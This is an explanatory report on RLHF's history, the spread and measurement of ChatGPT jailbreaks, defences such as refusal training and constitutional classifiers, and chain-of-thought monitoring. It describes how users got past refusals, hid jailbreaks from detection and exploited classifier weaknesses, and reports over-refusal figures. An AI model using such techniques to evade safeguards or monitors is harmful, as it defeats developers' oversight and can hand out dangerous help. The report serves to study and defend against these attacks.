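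Public data would have been a poor substitute for customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The model trained only on demonstrations also beat both. Much of the public data consists of classification and question answering, because those tasks are easy to score automatically. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Nobody could have collected these customers' prompts in 2019, before the product existed, so a longer head start would not have removed this part of the delay.

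OpenAI also screened candidate labellers on how well they recognised harmful text and responded to sensitive prompts. It then trained those it chose and answered their questions as they worked, as it had done for the summaries.

The training also lowered the model's scores on two reading-comprehension tests, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, and translation from French. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would not adopt a safety method that made their models less capable. A stronger penalty for drifting did not fully restore the scores, and it reduced the reward. The researchers recovered most of the loss by also training the model to predict some of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning, though InstructGPT remained behind GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

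The published accounts do not record how long each of these tasks took, but Christiano's history suggests that work on a product version began only after the summarisation project. OpenAI therefore released GPT-3 while its researchers were still improving the method, and did most of the work of adapting it for customers afterwards.

### Whether RLHF sped up AI

InstructGPT was also a better product. Kahn reports that customers could still choose GPT-3, but those who had tried both much preferred InstructGPT. A safety method that customers want will spread quickly, which shortens the mitigation lag. Some people who worry about AI risk object that such a method also attracts money and competitors, leaving less time to finish the remaining safety research.

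Oliver Habryka made this case in the comments under Christiano's 2023 post, soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been stopping them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF offered much finer control over this than training on examples. He also doubted that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, since the only other capabilities lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI.

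Christiano replied that RLHF mattered much less to ChatGPT than Habryka believed. The public had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3, and ChatGPT put one in a chat window that anyone could use. He expected that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and he had seen only modest differences between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. He also thought someone else would have done the same work once it became commercially important, and he named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial use.

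Even if avoiding RLHF had slowed AI down, Christiano did not think the delay would have been worth much. He thought people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, then invested more abruptly once they realised their mistake. He also expected most useful safety work to come late, when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so he placed less value on extra time early on.

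A few weeks later, Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had been aggressive towards users. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as another commenter guessed, its failure suggested that a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may have just trained it badly.

OpenAI's experiments give Habryka some support. In the summarisation study, human feedback clearly beat imitation, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations. Human feedback also led people to prefer a small model to one a hundred times its size, and the small model is cheaper to run. But these studies measured labellers' preferences, not whether people would have paid for a chatbot or investors would have rushed to fund its rivals. Settling the dispute would require knowing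 how the public would have received a ChatGPT trained only on example dialogues, which OpenAI never released.

The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than on its causes. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by perhaps a few days. Habryka put ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. He worried more that ChatGPT would draw in companies he considered less careful than the existing laboratories. Both men said their figures were guesses.

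Christiano was more persuaded by a different criticism, that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on methods that worked with smaller models. He had wanted RLHF in place so that researchers could move on to harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. Most of that work did not go well with GPT-3. He had expected it to start producing interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 versions, but was wrong by about a factor of 100. The early start gave OpenAI a countermeasure for GPT-3 but helped the follow-up research less than he had hoped.

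### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

Some form of training on preferences has since become a routine stage in building chatbots, though it need not follow OpenAI's original method. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) proposes learning the reward from demonstrations, without explicit human preferences. Christiano still thinks highly of RLHF, but in a footnote added long after his 2023 post, he wrote that people overestimate how much it changes a system's behaviour compared with the other training methods developers would have used.

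## ChatGPT and the study of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The original GPT-3 wasn't trained to refuse requests, and InstructGPT's trainers had put helpfulness first, so users had few refusals to get around. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, refused many requests, and users got past its refusals the same day. The first academic study came two and a half to eight months later, depending on which paper counts as the first.

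### What was new about ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT. The company took a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022 and applied RLHF with "the same methods as InstructGPT", except for how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue.

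The announcement does show ChatGPT behaving differently from InstructGPT. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. But OpenAI chose that example, and its staff made modest claims for the model. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Liam Fedus, an OpenAI scientist, told Heaven that they had not wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance". Jan Leike said in the same article that customers had been able to use the same basic models through OpenAI's interface for almost a year.

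Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further. NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other laboratories, many of which had built similar tools. However, he was talking about "underlying techniques", and Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, warned that the interview was less provocative than its headline. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a newsletter article from the first days after ChatGPT's release, said that the model wrote with more finesse and coherence than its predecessors but had kept their weaknesses.

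The change in access is much easier to establish. Unlike GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT was free to anyone who signed up. In *A new AI game*, Willison (2022) called it by far the most accessible interface to such a model he had seen. It had a million users within five days, according to a press account he quotes. OpenAI employees had bet on the first week's total, and the highest guess was 100,000. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched.

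Estimates of ChatGPT's user numbers over the following weeks vary widely. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* cites two people with knowledge of the figures, who put the number at more than 30 million after two months, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reports estimates of 100 million in January. The two figures may measure different things. Even by the lower one, far more people were using a language model than ever before.

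For jailbreaks, ChatGPT's release is the better date for the jump, because a jailbreak defeats a refusal and OpenAI presented the ability to reject inappropriate requests as a feature of ChatGPT. If we were considering ability alone, we could date the jump to early 2022, when the underlying model became available to customers.

### Red-teaming before the release

The weakness was already known. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had called reliable refusal an open research problem. Other developers were by then practising red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail, usually with permission, to study and fix the failures.

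In February 2022, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which Ethan Perez and colleagues automated red teaming. They had one language model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, producing more conversations than people could have read in a reasonable time. A third program, trained to recognise offensive text, flagged about 18,000 of the chatbot's answers, or 3.7%. The chatbot had received only written instructions to be polite and had no training in refusal, so the experiment could not measure how well a trained refusal holds up.

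Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published in August 2022, came closer to the later problem. Deep Ganguli and colleagues paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful answers from models in conversation. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, but plain language models did not. A reader of that study in late 2022 might reasonably have expected a large model trained with RLHF to resist attacks fairly well.

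ChatGPT's users had been posting jailbreaks for over three months when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tested the model before its release. They got dangerous information out of early versions, and OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse more such requests. The report warned that the finished model could still be jailbroken.

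### The first day and the first weeks

VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, apparently written on release day, mentions a user who had already flagged a harmful answer. By that evening, people had found several ways past the safeguards, according to the blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives the same date, 30 November, and collects 11 reports from 2022 and 2023.

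OpenAI had expected failures of this general kind before users reported specific ones. It admitted in its announcement that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that a separate filter for unsafe content would miss some cases. The company asked users to report problems and offered up to $500 in credits through a feedback contest. It was particularly interested in harmful answers that could come up when nobody was trying to break the model.

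Some early finders of jailbreaks did more than post screenshots. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, the forum post *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022) set out to collect the known jailbreaks and check which still worked. The finders also included a professional, the head of an Italian cybersecurity firm, who told The Times in *ChatGPT bot tricked into giving bomb-making instructions, say developers* (2022) that he could get ChatGPT to answer any question. The same article reports that OpenAI had already blocked some of the methods users had made public.

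The best-known jailbreak, DAN, came from a 22-year-old student who posted it on Reddit in December 2022. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that it stopped working for some users within days, and that they suspected OpenAI had intervened. The company declined to comment. Other users modified the prompt until it worked again and posted numbered versions, the fifth of which went viral in February 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, had told the newspaper in December that the company was updating ChatGPT weekly.

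### The first academic studies

Just before ChatGPT's release, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published a preprint on a problem closely related to jailbreaking. It showed, in November 2022, that simple handwritten inputs could make a language model disregard its instructions. In February 2023, Daniel Kang and colleagues posted a preprint on getting around the safeguards of commercial models, and in April Haoran Li and colleagues reported extracting private information from ChatGPT.

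In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (May 2023), Yi Liu and colleagues tested 78 jailbreak prompts written by users. It was probably the first study of users' own jailbreaks. In July, one paper proposed reasons why safety training fails, and another generated jailbreaks automatically. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues wrote that such work either covered fewer than 100 prompts from a single source or focused on generating new ones. They wanted to know which jailbreaks people were sharing, how long they lasted and how well they worked.

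### Counting jailbreaks in circulation

Shen and colleagues collected prompts from Reddit, Discord chat groups, websites that publish prompts, and two existing datasets. They relied on users' own labels to identify the jailbreaks. To check those labels, three people independently classified 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts and agreed almost perfectly. The first version of the paper appeared in August 2023 and the final one in 2024.

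| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | December 2022 to May 2023 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| Prompts collected | 6,387 | 15,140 |
| Jailbreaks among them | 666 | 1,405 |
| Models tested | 5 | 6 |
| Inputs in the main test | 46,800 | 107,250 |

Most of the accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 of the 803 in the final version, posted only one. But 28 accounts shared them over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account shared 36 over 250 days, moving on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard as they came out.

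Many of the 1,405 jailbreaks were variants of one another. Shen and colleagues grouped them by similarity of wording into 131 families, which they call "communities". About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for an average of 42 days. The 11 largest circulated for an average of 208 days. The researchers suggest that effective jailbreaks spread and acquire variants, while the others soon disappear.

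These figures give the time between the first and last sighting of a family, so they don't prove that any one prompt worked throughout. A family can also be older than its first sighting. The one that includes the student's jailbreak was first seen on 8 January 2023, although The Washington Post dates his Reddit post to the previous December.

#### How well they worked

Shen and colleagues' main test covered 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's rules prohibited, such as help with fraud or malware. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions of each kind. The researchers combined every question with 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 largest families, and submitted each combination five times. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question.

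GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, 69% with an average jailbreak, and almost 100% with the most effective one. GPT-4's figures were nearly identical, at 44%, 69% and almost 100%. So GPT-4's extra months of expert testing gave it no clear advantage against these prompts.

The average of 41% understates how well the safeguards worked against serious requests. OpenAI's rules also covered political lobbying, financial advice and legal opinions, and GPT-3.5 answered between 78% and 97% of questions on those topics without a jailbreak. It answered only 5% of the questions about illegal activity. Jailbreaks raised that to 52% on average, and the best one raised it to 100%.

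#### What happened when OpenAI updated the model

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The June update made almost no difference to the jailbreaks' success rates. After the November update, about 71% of the jailbreaks fell below a 10% success rate, including those that had previously worked best. The success rate without a jailbreak did not change, so OpenAI had not just made the model stricter. The November version also refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included a blocked jailbreak. Shen and colleagues therefore suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks.

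Three jailbreaks from the smaller families still succeeded against the safeguard more than 80% of the time. The researchers also altered the blocked jailbreaks, which raised their best success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. The data end in December 2023, weeks after the update, so they contain few jailbreaks that people could have written in response to it.

The table and the users who saw jailbreaks fail within days in December 2022 may both be right, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI changed the ChatGPT website weekly, whereas Shen and colleagues used the developer interface to test model versions that stayed the same. Blocking one wording also does little to stop a family of jailbreaks whose wording keeps changing. Five of the most effective jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for over 240 days.

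### DEF CON

In August 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, the organisers of a public red-teaming event tried to gather a large crowd of testers, as the internet had, while keeping records as a study would. Over two and a half days at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people each spent 50 minutes at a prepared laptop, trying to make eight language models fail at set challenges. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The challenges covered false information, bias and privacy as well as getting round safeguards.

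Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, published the results in April 2024, about eight months later. Participants held more than 17,000 conversations, and judges accepted roughly 15% of them as successful. That rate is not comparable with Shen and colleagues' figures, because participants were mostly inventing their own attempts on the spot and many of the challenges did not involve a refusal.

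DEF CON had about seven times as many participants as Anthropic's study, but the DEF CON results only became public 16 months after ChatGPT's release. By then, some of the companies had replaced the models that participants had attacked.

### Why users were months ahead

Lack of access had slowed the study of GPT-3, but it can explain little of the delay in studying ChatGPT jailbreaks, because academics could use ChatGPT from the day it was released to the public.

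The number of people looking for jailbreaks explains more. If only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's first million users tried to get past its refusals, that would be 1,000 people, about three times as many as Anthropic had hired and twenty times as many as tested GPT-4. They also had an incentive to share what they found because a successful jailbreak made an entertaining post, and others could improve on it within hours. It didn't matter if most attempts failed, because one success was enough to discover a jailbreak.

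A study of jailbreaks has to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, so Shen and colleagues needed comparable questions, repeated trials and a rule for what counts as an answer. They also wanted to know how long jailbreaks last, which nobody could have measured in the first week. The largest families of jailbreaks circulated for about seven months on average, so at least some of the delay was unavoidable. The rest was time for analysis and writing, as the data in the first version end on 7 May 2023, three months before the preprint appeared.

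Some users also kept their discoveries from outsiders. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and users had asked each other not to share it, to avoid detection. A researcher who watched only public forums would have learned of that family months late.

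Comparing a forum post with a paper is therefore a little unfair to the academics. Users found the failure first but could not say how common it was, which requests it affected most or whether an update had fixed it. OpenAI did not have to wait for such studies to act. By early March 2023 it had updated ChatGPT several times and was adding successful attacks to its training data, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by Willison (2023).

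### The lags

All intervals run from or to 30 November 2022. The lag before the first systematic study of jailbreaks depends on what counts as systematic. Kang and colleagues have the earliest claim, Liu and colleagues were probably the first to test a collection of users' jailbreaks, and Shen and colleagues were the first to measure how jailbreaks spread and how long they last.

| Measure | Event | Interval |
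|---|---|---|
| Lead | OpenAI calls reliable refusal an open problem | 10 months |
| Lead | DeepMind's automated red-teaming | Almost 10 months |
| Lead | Anthropic's human red-teaming | 3 months |
| Discovery lag | First public reports | Less than a day |
| Study lag | Kang and colleagues | About 2½ months |
| Study lag | Liu and colleagues | Just under 6 months |
| Study lag | Shen and colleagues, first version | 8 months |
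| Mitigation lag | Content filter already in place at release | None |
| Mitigation lag | First jailbreaks apparently blocked | Days |

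## How long it took to defend against jailbreaks

OpenAI seems to have blocked some jailbreaks within days of ChatGPT's release, but users got around the blocks by rewording the prompts. Blocking a known prompt takes much less work than repairing the weakness behind it. A repair would have to stop jailbreaks that nobody has written yet without making the model refuse ordinary requests. No company had managed this by mid-2026, though some had made certain jailbreaks much harder to find.

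Much of the recent work concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer nearly any prohibited question in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains why with the example of someone who needs help with every step of a long and dangerous process. If the person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, they would get one at nearly every step. The calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, so it is only an illustration.

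### Refusal training

In refusal training, a developer collects harmful requests, including jailbreaks that have already worked, and trains the model to refuse them. This changes only the model's parameters, so there is no extra program to run. OpenAI was already doing this in March 2023, but the June update that Shen and colleagues tested hardly helped.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a frontier model is so slow and expensive that its refusals are often months behind the newest jailbreaks. Refusals learned from old examples may also carry over poorly to new attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from human attackers on two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. The version without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the version with it to about 14%. Both rates are low, probably because the attackers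 had altered their questions so much that even when a model didn't refuse, its answer often didn't count as harmful in the test.

Developers also have to keep models from refusing harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests in one test, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most serious biology requests, up from 4.2% for GPT-5.5.

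Refusal training gives little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then remove the training cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) adds that a developer cannot patch a model it no longer hosts.

### Classifiers around the model

A classifier is a separate program that reads a user's request or a model's answer and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. ChatGPT launched with a filter of this kind. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a more specialised kind.

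Anthropic's researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the list prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for every category. The researchers created more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreaks, then trained one classifier to read requests and another to read answers. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

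The second classifier has to work while the answer is appearing on the user's screen. After each word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as an estimate crosses the threshold. A lower estimate later on cannot undo the stop. During training, the researchers therefore gradually replaced the current estimate with the highest one so far:

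score = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If the estimates for three successive words are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the score at the third word is 0.3 when ω is 0, 0.5 when ω is 0.5, and 0.7 when ω is 1. Using only the highest estimate from the start of training could have made it unstable, because a single word in each answer would have determined what the classifier learned.

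### Paying people to break them

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering rewards for jailbreaks. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes of this kind, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per jailbreak, depending on how many questions it worked on. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic described the system's design to the participants and, for most of the programme, let them revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed.

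The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When answers had to be fully as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues think even the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product. The researchers then trained an improved version from a smaller model, with a longer list of harmless subjects. It cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computation rose by 23.7%. That version covered only chemical weapons. When the improved method was applied to the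 prototype's broader range of subjects, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The paid attackers had not tried to break either of these newer versions.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model in a challenge with eight levels. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had spent a total of about 3,700 hours. Anthropic eventually reported that four people had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

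The 2025 system that withstood thousands of hours of attack was not usable in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a usable version of the same design, a pair of classifiers with thresholds set to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which worked on all eight target questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours each. Individual attackers reported those hours, so they are not comparable with the 2025 total for all participants.

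The main weakness of the old pair of classifiers was that the one reading the answers had no access to the requests. Anthropic's replacement reads requests and answers together. Attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in the replacement in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. The rate is about half as high, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, the researchers had a small classifier read everything and pass about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. They then added linear probes, which apply a simple formula to the model's internal activity as it writes. Probes cost very little because the model computes that activity anyway.

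The finished system needs less than a fortieth of the computation used by the first classifier that read whole exchanges, and it flags 0.05% of traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Participants in the reward programme had not found one for the version without probes either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

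### Detectors that keep learning

A classifier trained only once goes out of date as jailbreaks change. Piet and colleagues measured how fast this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month of data and never retrained it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week on the latest requests, using its own verdicts as labels without human checks. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, retraining cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%. This worked as well as having people label every request.

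Self-training succeeded because most new jailbreaks in 2023 resembled older ones, so the detector could usually label them correctly and learn from the differences. If a completely new kind appears, the detector may label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues built a second tool for such cases, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other questions known to be harmful. This tool still missed 4.1% of jailbreaks when set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, but it caught some new kinds that the first detector had missed.

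These results are probably too optimistic for 2026. Piet and colleagues drew some of the jailbreaks from a website based on their popularity there, which may differ from how often people used them. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. Anthropic's participants knew about the classifiers and could earn money by beating them.

### Comparing defences

Success rates from different tests are hard to compare. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, models with refusal training alone failed against about 14% of the prompts from human attackers but 86% of the computer-generated ones. The prompts and the grading both differed, so refusal training could have looked strong or weak depending on which test a researcher chose.

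Until 2024, research groups often chose their own harmful questions, attacks and rules for counting a success. HarmBench in February 2024 and JailbreakBench in March, about 14 and 16 months after ChatGPT's release, each offered a shared set of harmful requests and a common way of judging the answers. A fair comparison of detectors also has to hold the rate of mistaken refusals constant, because any detector can catch more jailbreaks by blocking more requests. Piet and colleagues therefore let each detector block 1% of harmless requests. At that rate, PromptGuard, an existing detector, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, while their own detector missed 2.0% without retraining and 0.2% with it.

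Shared benchmarks did not settle how well models resist jailbreaks. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, that company documents, academic papers and social media posts still conflicted on this. His team uses a rougher measure, the time its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

### How long expert testers need

Davies compared two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. His team broke the first in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak and over seven hours of work, about 40 times as much. A novice would probably have needed far longer. But AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested.

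The gains were also narrow. On one model, Davies' team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company may therefore truthfully report strong safeguards for biology while users are posting harmful answers on other subjects. The time also varied across recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

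The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attributes the improvement to the effort companies put into safeguards, and doubts that more capable models are much harder to jailbreak. In a public contest it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). This weakens the case that capability explains the improvement, but it doesn't show that effort does, because the contest did not measure effort. The difference between 5 hours and 10 minutes is better evidence for effort, because the model's ability was the same in both tests. Part of that difference may come from the subject tested, since AISI researchers note that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend without blocking useful work.

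In 2026, AISI's testers kept finding universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, a field with many legitimate uses. In GPT-5.5 they found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objected that the company was "grading its own homework".

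AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds before its general release in July 2026. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block these specific jailbreaks before the release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI's testers could see the exact rules, the classifiers' live verdicts and the reasoning of the model that monitored the exchanges. Real attackers would probably need longer because they would have none of this information.

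OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used over 700,000 GPU hours. With the most effective jailbreak it found, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The monitoring system caught 94.8% of deliberately difficult biology test cases, but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

### What research on images contributed

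Neural networks that recognise images have a similar weakness. By 2013, researchers had found that they could make a network misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They spent much of the following decade trying to build networks that resist these "adversarial examples". This research began about nine years before ChatGPT was released, but it did not produce a dependable defence. When Anthropic introduced its classifiers in 2025, it said it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

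The image research helped people think about jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues, for example, took from it the distinction between attacks that work only once and those that work on many requests or models. Security researchers already expected attackers to find ways around any successful defence, and Cunningham and colleagues cite work from 2010 and 2019 that makes this point. It is therefore sensible to tell paid attackers how a defence works before trusting it. Jailbreak researchers did not have to discover this themselves, because they could have learned it from either the image research or ordinary computer security.

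The defences themselves carried over less easily. A researcher protecting an image classifier can limit the problem to very small changes in a picture, but a jailbreak can be any text. Many image studies also concerned attacks that a computer had to calculate, whereas ChatGPT's users wrote jailbreaks by hand. Piet and colleagues borrowed the idea of continuous retraining from work on detecting malicious phone apps and network intrusions. The earlier work on images therefore probably saved more time in testing defences than in building them.

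### The mitigation lag

The mitigation lag for a partial defence was just under 30 months, from the release of ChatGPT to May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with constitutional classifiers. These classifiers make universal jailbreaks harder to find, but they cover only requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As of mid-2026, no defence reliably stopped new jailbreaks.

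| Countermeasure | Time from ChatGPT's release | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | None | Users got past the safeguards the same day |
| First jailbreaks apparently blocked | Days | Reworded versions worked |
| Apparent jailbreak detection in GPT-3.5 | Just over 11 months | Some jailbreaks still worked, as did altered versions of blocked ones |
| Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | Just under 30 months | Most other subjects, and universal jailbreaks that take longer to find |
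| Reliable defence against new jailbreaks | Still open | |

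## Reasoning models and the monitoring of their chains of thought

A reasoning model writes out long intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that leads to good answers. Safety researchers care about the chain of thought because a person or another program can check it for signs of misbehaviour that don't appear in the answer. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and published a first test of monitoring its reasoning the same day. More detailed studies followed six to eight months later, and some of their methods predated o1 by more than a year.

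### From prompting to training

Researchers first got written reasoning out of ordinary language models by showing them examples of it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a few solved problems before each new one, as Brown and colleagues had done with GPT-3. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples contained only answers. When they also showed the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on a set of maths word problems, but it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots brought no improvement, so the content of the steps mattered.

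OpenAI trained o1 to reason instead of relying on examples in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. With a single attempt at each problem on a 2024 exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 9%, o1-preview solved 45%, and the finished o1, which was not yet available, solved 74%.

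Users saw only a summary of o1's reasoning. OpenAI said that monitoring the reasoning would work only if it was not trained to follow the company's content rules, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted this as a wish to stop rivals from training on o1's reasoning. As a developer who builds on such models, he was unhappy with the decision to hide it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights and visible reasoning, so outsiders could study the full text.

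Training models to reason, rather than just prompting them to, also changed what their reasoning might reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that an ordinary chatbot's reasoning is part of its output, which developers train to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model is rewarded mainly for its final answer, so its reasoning may contain things, such as an intention to cheat, that training has discouraged in the answer.

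### Why hard problems need written reasoning

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. Results move only up the stack, so a lower layer cannot use a higher layer's results unless the model first writes them down as text, which enters at the bottom. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the written text.

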